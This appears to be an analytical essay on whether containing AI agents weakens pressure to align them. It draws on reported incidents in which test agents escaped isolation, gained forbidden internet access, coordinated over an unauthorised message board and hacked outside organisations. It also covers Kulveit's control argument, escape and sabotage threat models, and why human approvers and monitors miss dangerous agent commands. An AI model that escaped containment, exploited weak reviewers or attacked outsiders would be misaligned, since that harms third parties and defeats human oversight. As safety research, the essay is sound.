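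METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI has given METR the transcripts of its own. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was not part of the inquiry into the hacking. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's general case about misalignment, but the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's own report.

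Most of the evidence about Anthropic's incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic. It is more credible than that suggests because the company published the Mythos 5 transcript, its second verdict was less flattering than its first, and AISI found the same bias in a different incident. But AISI worked closely with Anthropic and shared findings with it, so the two studies are not fully independent.

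### Isolation or a sound model

Anthropic's incidents give the strongest support to containment. If the test environments had been disconnected from the internet, no outside organisation would have been harmed, regardless of the models' beliefs or goals. Irregular and Anthropic could have checked for a connection without understanding biased reasoning.

The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of the argument that isolation would have prevented the harm, because OpenAI did try to isolate its agents and they got out. The argument holds for OpenAI's test only if "isolation" means isolation that those agents could not defeat, and OpenAI did not know beforehand that its isolation fell short of this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

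AISI's runs are better evidence for the importance of disposition, because different models faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Every model had internet access and ran without its usual filters, so those conditions alone can't explain the difference.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be. Most of Mythos 5's actions were part of one connected series, and some of its later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent. Some of the other models may not have been able to get that far. Faulty instructions also led agents in some runs to think they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

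Luck and other people's precautions limited the damage in AISI's case. A maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in a secure environment. AISI writes that in several cases more damage was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Those people were containing somebody else's agent without having agreed to. They would not have had to if the model had been aligned or if its tester had restricted its access.

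Isolation is the obvious first remedy for a test, because the targets are fictional and the agent has little need to reach the real world. It would hinder agents at work much more, since many of them need the internet or a live network. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards would be on.

A military cyber unit that uses agents to attack an adversary's networks could not rely on the two safeguards that would most clearly have stopped the attacks by Anthropic's models, because it would have to connect its agents to real systems and switch off any filter that blocks hacking. It could still limit what each agent can reach and monitor it live. But the agent would also need to recognise which systems it was allowed to attack, and to stop when it reached any other.

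## Does containment weaken the pressure to fix the models?

Fire insurers have long worried that a shopkeeper with a policy will be less careful with the stove. They call this *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone or something else will bear the consequences of failure. Even an honest owner may decide that sprinklers aren't worth the money if the insurer would pay for a fire. Insurers respond by making the owner pay the first part of any loss, charging less for buildings with sprinklers, and sending inspectors.

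The developer and the deployer of an AI agent can each come to rely on the other's precautions. A developer may put less effort into training away a harmful disposition if its customers have safeguards, because there will be fewer accidents and the customers will bear much of the cost of those that still happen. A bank whose agent can only read accounts, for example, has little reason to complain that the agent would misuse the power to move money. A deployer may likewise spend less on safeguards if the developer has assured it that the model is well aligned.

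### When the developer relies on its customers

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, the developer first brings the model to some level of safety and the deployer then adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each pays for its own contribution, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds.

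Suppose revenue is four times the final level of safety, the developer and the deployer split it equally, and a contribution of *x* costs *x*². Without any rules, each contributes 1. The final level is 2, and each earns 4 and spends 1. A regulator then requires the deployer to reach at least 1.8. Even though the level is already higher, this rule gives the developer a reason to contribute nothing. The deployer will have to reach 1.8 anyway, so the developer would save 1 and lose only 0.4 in revenue.

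| Invented scenario | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.1, deployer 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe, while rules on both the companies make it safer and leave both companies better off. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on deployers alone backfire in a wide range of settings. They also warn that rules on developers alone could give deployers a "free pass" for harmful uses.

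In this example, the developer cuts back because the rule guarantees that the deployer will make up the shortfall. If the deployer added safeguards voluntarily, the developer would still contribute 1, assuming every unit of safety is worth the same amount. But extra safety is probably worth less once a product is fairly safe, in which case voluntary safeguards could also reduce the developer's effort.

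*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing deployers and does not find the backfiring effect. The developer may still invest too little in safety, but here the reason is that its fees recover only part of the benefit a safer model brings to its customers. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Minimum standards for the developer or the deployers raise safety in this model, although strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

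Neither model measures how AI companies behave. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers everyday errors such as bad advice, where the losses fall on the deployer. Both models treat the deployer's contribution mainly as further training. That is an imperfect substitute for the developer's work, and containment is a worse one because it leaves the AI's disposition unchanged. The models still suggest that a deployer worried about moral hazard should ask the developer for specific improvements as well as adding its own safeguards.

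### Kulveit's argument about missing accidents

Besides customers, governments and the public put pressure on developers. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks containment could weaken that pressure too. He made the argument in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* in March 2025 and described it as mostly a guess about how events would go.

Kulveit writes that AI control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If it is going badly, a misaligned model will sooner or later try to do something harmful, and the safeguards may stop it. He thinks the rest of society would have stopped most such attempts without the safeguards, because it is hard for any single agent to overthrow a government or take over the world. In that case, people would have seen a moderately large accident, which he calls a warning shot, and might have forced the laboratories to work harder on alignment.

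An attempt that a company stops internally is much less likely to have that effect. The company has strong reasons to play it down, and Kulveit expected "vague, sanitized communications" saying that the safety systems had worked as designed. The safeguards may still be too weak for the most capable models. Containment would then prevent the moderate accidents but leave small incidents that change nothing and catastrophes that come too late to learn from.

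He doesn't object to every kind of containment. He says barriers based on formal methods or theory have a better chance of holding in new situations. He also suspects that control research takes some resources away from alignment, but doesn't think this is the main effect.

In the comments, Kulveit compares containment to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year flood. Because the river seems safe, people build houses beside it. A fifty-year flood then destroys more houses than it would have without the dam, and the dam may burst and make the flood worse.

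His original argument was that losing a warning shot keeps people from learning about the danger. The dam example adds that people might also expose themselves to more danger by building houses near the river, even if they knew that the dam had limits. A town could prevent this by building the dam and also banning construction near the river. The equivalent for AI would be to add safeguards without giving agents more dangerous work.

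Safeguards that prevent a moderate accident also prevent the warning it would have given. Whether that loss outweighs the protection depends on how strongly people would have reacted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of an eventual catastrophe is 10% if no moderate accident happens, and that governments would cut it to 4% after one. If there is an even chance of such an accident without safeguards, the overall risk is 7%. Safeguards that prevent the accident would then reduce the overall risk only if they brought the 10% below 7% by themselves. If governments would cut the risk only to 9%, the safeguards would have to bring it below 9.5%. This calculation leaves out the harm to the victims of the moderate accident, which is a further reason to prevent it.

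### What readers replied

One commenter thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it, since monitoring catches attempts at misbehaviour and those attempts are evidence. Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence, because a company's safety team might learn a great deal while the public learns nothing. He gave the example of aviation, where governments often acted on known problems only after people had died.

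The same commenter argued that many harms would never become public accidents. A model might sabotage safety research, or secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. Without safeguards, people might not notice either one. Of the strategies the commenter listed, only an escape could lead to an accident more shocking than a failed attempt, and a capable model would probably wait until it had a good chance of succeeding. The commenter therefore didn't expect public accidents, especially deadly ones, until it was too late.

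Kulveit expects a smoother range of incidents, because he thinks even quite clever AIs will make mistakes when they try to hide. He would prefer less capable systems to make those mistakes. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in 2023. He guesses that proper control measures would have prevented the episode. The commenter doesn't think Sydney did much to make society respond.

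Another reader objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. On this view, refusing to build the dam means leaving today's houses unprotected because others might build foolishly later. Kulveit replied that he wasn't telling anyone to create warning shots, but the reader had understood that and was objecting to not preventing them.

One commenter also asked whether the argument would support publishing the weights of an AI able to do whole fields of research by itself, since the resulting havoc would provide plenty of warning. The commenter thought publication would kill too many people and make it almost impossible to slow AI development afterwards. The question tests the argument well, because anyone who accepts the argument but opposes publication has to explain why some preventable accidents are useful enough to allow and others aren't.

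### What the companies did after July 2026

The attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations were the kind of event Kulveit had in mind, serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the OpenAI incident a "warning shot", and OpenAI later used the same words.

OpenAI's responses before and after the attack allow a rough comparison between trouble that stays inside a company and trouble that reaches outsiders. In late May, weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that another team found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, closed the weaknesses they had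 found and allowed the evaluations to resume. OpenAI responded more broadly only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack and OpenAI had discovered that its own agents were responsible.

This fits Kulveit's expectation that companies do little about problems nobody outside has seen. But it isn't evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger and played it down. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

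After the attack, OpenAI strengthened both containment and training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions during long jobs. The new monitoring needed 20% more computing power, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

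The attack was one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might cross its own warning threshold for hacking ability, and its rules required stronger safeguards before work could continue. The slowdown was short for Astra, since OpenAI published the model's system card in September. In August, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported that it was unclear whether the remedies would be enough.

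Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It asked external testers to check that their environments were sealed, that the tasks were possible, and that someone or something could stop a run. Its explanation in July had focused mainly on a misconfigured internet connection, but by the end of August it was also describing two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning and recklessness. A company that wanted to use containment as an excuse could have kept to the July explanation.

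The incidents also led more than 1,000 technology workers to sign a petition asking the US government to support an industry-wide slowdown. On 27 August, Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause. Four days later, Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". This is a stronger public commitment than a promise to improve its own test environments, but it depends on other companies and governments agreeing.

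The accounts of the Hugging Face attack were detailed. OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages and the outside investigators' report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt and his colleagues state that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

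But OpenAI still controlled much of what the investigators could examine. Jackson and Ford point out that they couldn't use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data and suggests experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes. So in this case, a failure of containment increased the demand for evidence about training.

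All of these incidents got past containment or happened where it was missing, whereas Kulveit's prediction was about incidents that containment stops. There is much less evidence about those. In its August post, Anthropic mentions that its models had used various configuration errors in its test environments without compromising any outside system, but it gives these cases far less space than the attacks on real organisations. That is understandable, though it means the public learns much less about them, as Kulveit expected.

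Companies do sometimes take expensive steps on such evidence when no public accident or outside victim has forced them to. Anthropic had already discarded three days of training in February and frozen its training environments in April. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, because its models and its use of agents were advancing faster than its defences.

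The hardest case for defenders of containment may be a hypothetical one in which it prevents the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. If that monitoring had been running and staff had acted on the alert, they would probably have prevented the break-in, but there might also have been no outside investigation, petition or two-week pause. Nobody can check that, and OpenAI might have responded seriously to an alert that described the whole plan, but its response to the earlier signs gives some reason to doubt it.

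The attacks are also evidence against the commenter's prediction that there would be no public accidents until it was too late. The agents had no evident plan to take power. They were trying to get good scores on a test, and they attracted attention and did limited damage. Accidents like these leave time for a response, as Kulveit hoped. But they don't show that he was right to think better safeguards would make the next accident larger. If he was, containment would be dangerous and not just less useful than it looks.

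### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general argument in *AI Safety*, which would apply even if every stopped incident became public. They describe a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. It would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

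Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, since apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously allow the instruments to become more dangerous.

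The argument applies to alignment as well as containment, so it isn't a reason to prefer retraining to safeguards. If a model behaves well for longer, developers also have more time to build a more powerful one before the first disaster.

Whether delaying a failure does more harm than good depends partly on how certain the failure is. Suppose an early failure would cause 10 units of harm and safety measures would delay it until it caused 15. If failure is certain, the measures make things worse. But if they also give a 50% chance of avoiding failure altogether, the expected harm falls to 7.5. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because it depends on fallible people and equipment and requires fine control, whereas powerful systems can do damage almost at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons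 to expect that failure will be hard to avoid, but they don't show that it is certain.

They also consider measures that reduce the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, which is closer to what containment does. They accept that such measures can be valuable, but warn that the measures might make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows at an increasing rate until the failure, less predictable timing alone can raise the average damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years until failure. A failure in year five causes 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average time to failure is still five years, but the expected damage is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units.

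Another problem with the argument is that it is about the first failure rather than the total harm. The philosophers discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though this makes the first successful attack larger. They agree, but reply that with AI, a smaller disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, so developers will reach the dangerous systems sooner. Both replies are claims about how people would behave and need evidence, like Kulveit's.

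### Using safer agents for riskier work

The dam and the funding are examples of *risk compensation*, taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It differs from moral hazard in that the person taking the risk may be the only one harmed, such as a driver who drives less carefully because he is wearing a seat belt and hits a tree.

Under the earlier formula, an organisation expects 0.5 harms a year if its agents do *N* = 10,000 risky tasks, with a chance *p* = 0.001 that an agent attempts harm and a chance *m* = 0.05 that containment misses the attempt. Safeguards that cut *m* tenfold reduce the expected harms to 0.05 a year. But if the organisation responds by giving its agents 100,000 such tasks a year, the expected harms return to 0.5.

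It now gets ten times as much work done for the same harm, which might be reasonable if it bears the harm itself. That choice is much worse for outsiders who bear the harm, since they are no safer than before. The formula also counts every harm equally. If the new tasks give agents access to more sensitive systems, each failure could do more damage, and the total harm would then be greater than before the safeguards improved.

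Studies of car safety suggest that people usually don't offset all of the added safety by taking more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving so much more dangerously that it saved no lives overall. Later research has often found smaller effects. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths in the United States, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

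Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* likewise says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety technology without eliminating them, but warns that AI may be different because companies compete. Drivers who start wearing seat belts are not competing with each other in this way.

The web app is based on a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies choose between safety and performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with everyone. Each company could then sell an equally capable but safer system, or accept the old level of risk and sell a more capable one. If its rivals choose the more capable system, a company may have to follow, and competition can eliminate the discovery's entire safety benefit.

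A safety improvement reduces the risk if more performance would be prohibitively expensive, because companies can't then trade the extra safety for a more capable system. Small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies have already pushed performance as far as they can, while more cautious companies still have room to take extra risks. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation says this requires restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely in practice.

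Research on races gives mixed evidence about whether lower risk would make companies less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies facing a shared risk of disaster race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. That suggests safety measures could encourage a race by lowering the risk. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition and not on the level of risk. If real companies behave like those participants, weakening the safeguards wouldn't make them more careful.

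Modeling Cooperation's example begins with a breakthrough in alignment, not containment, so correcting a model's training can lead to riskier use in the same way. In the formula, cutting *p* tenfold and then giving agents ten times as many tasks also leaves expected harms at 0.5 a year.

A deployer might instead relax its safeguards after good alignment results. Suppose tests show that retraining has cut *p* tenfold, and the deployer lets *m* rise from 0.05 to 0.5 because it accepts the old level of harm. If the model recognised many of the tests as tests and *p* has really only halved, expected harms are 10,000 × 0.0005 × 0.5 = 2.5 a year, five times as many as before the retraining. Lt. Gen. Eubank hopes to gradually reduce the guardrails around the Army's agents, which carries this risk if the evidence of good conduct is weaker than it looks.

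Developers face the same temptation. Anthropic released the more usable version of Mythos 5, a decision it later regretted. The choice was easier because that version's alignment scores were only slightly worse.

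## Do safeguards and good test scores make people careless?

Moral hazard and complacency can both lead a reviewer to approve an agent's requests without reading them. In moral hazard, the reviewer decides that careful reading isn't worth the time because somebody else will bear the consequences of any damage. In complacency, the reviewer becomes less attentive because things appear to be safe. This can happen after 300 harmless requests, even to a reviewer with every reason to read carefully. Making reviewers bear the consequences of their mistakes is an obvious answer to moral hazard, but it may do little about complacency, because a complacent reviewer doesn't expect to make a mistake.

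Containment can cause complacency when people trust the safeguards, and correction can cause it when they trust the test scores.

### Why people miss rare failures

Psychologists studied complacency in pilots and other operators of automated systems long before there were AI agents. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and something goes wrong as a result. The problem tends to be worse with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper describes, people noticed more of the automation's failures when failures were common, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

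Having other work to do seems to be an important cause of carelessness. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had volunteers do two simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did it well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

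People also miss things just because they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

To find out why, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated a searcher's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from harmless items, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. If *H* is the share of targets reported, *F* is the share of harmless items wrongly reported, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

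sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Suppose a reviewer reports 90% of dangerous items and 10% of harmless ones. Her sensitivity is about 2.56 and her criterion is zero. If she becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm and her criterion rises to 0.78, she reports 2% of harmless items and 69% of dangerous ones. Her sensitivity hasn't changed, but she now misses 31% of dangerous items instead of 10%.

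Caruso and colleagues found roughly this. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the effect. Most of the studies also used pictures, and reading an agent's commands is a different task.

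The shift is sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful. If ten of 1,000 items are dangerous, the reviewer in the example would at first make about 100 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. With the higher criterion, she would make about 23. But she would miss three dangerous items instead of one, which is a bad trade if one of them could bring down a network.

Successful retraining can weaken containment in this way even if the model does nothing to evade it. In the earlier example, retraining cut harmful attempts tenfold, which lowered expected harms from 0.5 a year to 0.05. But if the safeguard is a person who misses four times as large a share of attempts after the retraining, expected harms fall only to 0.2. The retraining is still worthwhile, but it reduces harm less than the fall in attempts suggests.

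### People who approve what agents do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic once put the figure at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

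An experiment in the same article is more worrying. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work to do with the tool. For each tester, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

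The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had handled 50 requests before seeing it may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, in which an automated check now reviews most actions instead of the user. Even so, the catch rate was 17% at best, and human approval would not look like a strong safeguard even if the true rate were much higher.

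The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. People stopped only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both the check and a person's approval would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. An organisation that treated the two as independent safeguards, with miss rates of 11% and 86%, would expect about 100 dangerous commands to get through, but 110 would have.

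Experienced users are less likely to approve each step an agent takes. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent by watching for moments when they need to step in.

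That may be true of ordinary mistakes. The interruptions are weaker evidence that people are watching for danger, because the most common reasons for them were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user would have neither reason to interrupt an agent that did something harmful quickly and competently.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. These unclear requests shouldn't count as evidence of complacency, since even an attentive user would have had little information to judge them by. Because the reports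 are complaints rather than a random sample, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

People without a technical background have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in this group had fewer requests to review but allowed 46% of the seven.

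A third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison of approval rates was exploratory, some people in the third group hadn't been randomly assigned to it, and the group only saw requests that their own rules had let through. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, because a traveller might be glad of a lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

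### One layer of defence and dismissed warnings

Organisations can be complacent too. As part of its security work in the spring of 2026, Anthropic increased monitoring of the agents its own staff used, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those in environments run by outside companies. It watched some high-risk tests live, but usually had software review only a sample of the records afterwards.

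After the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. People who believe that an agent can't reach the outside world have little reason to watch it closely. Anthropic doesn't say what its staff were thinking, so although this looks like complacency, they may have been short of time or assumed that the outside company was responsible.

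Anthropic's monitoring of its training tasks failed in a different way. Automated monitors flagged training environments that rewarded cheating or didn't work, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Overwork is a more plausible main explanation than the rarity of real faults, because every flag needed a person's decision, the staff couldn't keep up, and faulty environments were common that spring.

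It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise. Precision may matter more in the long run, because reviewers who have seen many false alarms have good reason to expect another. These reviewers were also part of the effort to correct the models' training, since a flawed environment can teach a model the behaviour that other training is meant to remove. Their mistakes may therefore have made the models behave worse, as well as making them harder to contain.

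### How people read a score of zero

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its recent models scored zero on the blackmail test. Bölling then wrote in *Anthropic finds answer*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the problem "is now considered solved" and that there were no longer any cases of the models blackmailing anyone.

Anthropic had claimed much less. The zero came from one evaluation, and the company had published caveats about the limits of its auditing and the risks of training on scenarios like the test. Bölling told readers that the original scenarios were highly contrived, but left out these other caveats. Anthropic itself may have made the matter sound more settled than it was by naming a single original cause in its post on X, internet text that portrays AI as evil.

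One article can't show what most people believed, and there is no sign that it led any deployer to loosen its safeguards. But a manager who read it before buying an agent could easily have concluded that Claude would not turn against its operators. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies.

The people who design the tests were also surprised. Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. It has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

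The audits had found milder versions of the same faults. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. Anthropic published both findings, so it knew about the faults, but it did not know how extreme they could become. It says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

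People are careless when they treat the mild cases that an audit found as the worst that the model would do. A gap in the audit alone isn't a sign of carelessness, because no developer can test everything. Anthropic arguably made a related mistake in July, when it relied on what its models had written about their beliefs, a judgement it later withdrew.

### Agents in teams check less too

People get tired and distracted, so a deployer may prefer to have AI agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also check less when they work in a group.

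In one task, the researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers who all used the same model.

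With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always do worse in teams, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

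The agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did. Across all five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points. That is good evidence for their explanation, which they call diffusion of responsibility, but the same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. This fault also differs from a tired reviewer's inattention, because each agent may have been doing its own job carefully while nobody was checking the whole program.

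Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. The study also doesn't show that the same remedy would work for people, though trying it would take little effort.

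### What makes people more careful?

Telling reviewers to pay attention is unlikely to be enough. The 2010 review found that neither training nor instructions prevent *automation bias*, in which people follow a faulty automated aid or overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

Planting test cases among the real ones has better evidence behind it. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried this with students who searched for two rare letters, T and O. In one experiment, 80% of the planted cases contained one of the letters and 20% contained the other. Students found 78.9% of the real examples of the frequently planted letter, up from 70.5% without planted cases. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9%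 to 69.9% could have been due to chance.

Planted cases seem to work by making people expect a target more often, and they direct attention towards things that look like the planted targets. A reviewer who regularly sees planted commands to delete files will probably get better at catching deletions, but may not notice an agent that quietly changes a report's conclusion. Training a model on near-copies of a test has a similar problem. Varied cases might help more, but Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes and say this needs further research.

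Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people examine each scan. Becker and colleagues report that airports using projected weapons detected more threats than airports without them, but the detailed performance data are classified.

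The type of feedback matters too. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result of every search made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Feedback on planted cases emphasizes targets instead, since every planted case contains one. A deployer could therefore tell reviewers whenever they miss a planted command, without congratulating them each time they approve a harmless command. Planted cases also measure how much protection a reviewer provides. Before Anthropic's experiment, a manager might have assumed that professional programmers would stop most clearly dangerous commands.

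The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests. If time on the task is the cause, replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one should help. But even at the start of a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so rotation alone wouldn't have made them a reliable safeguard.

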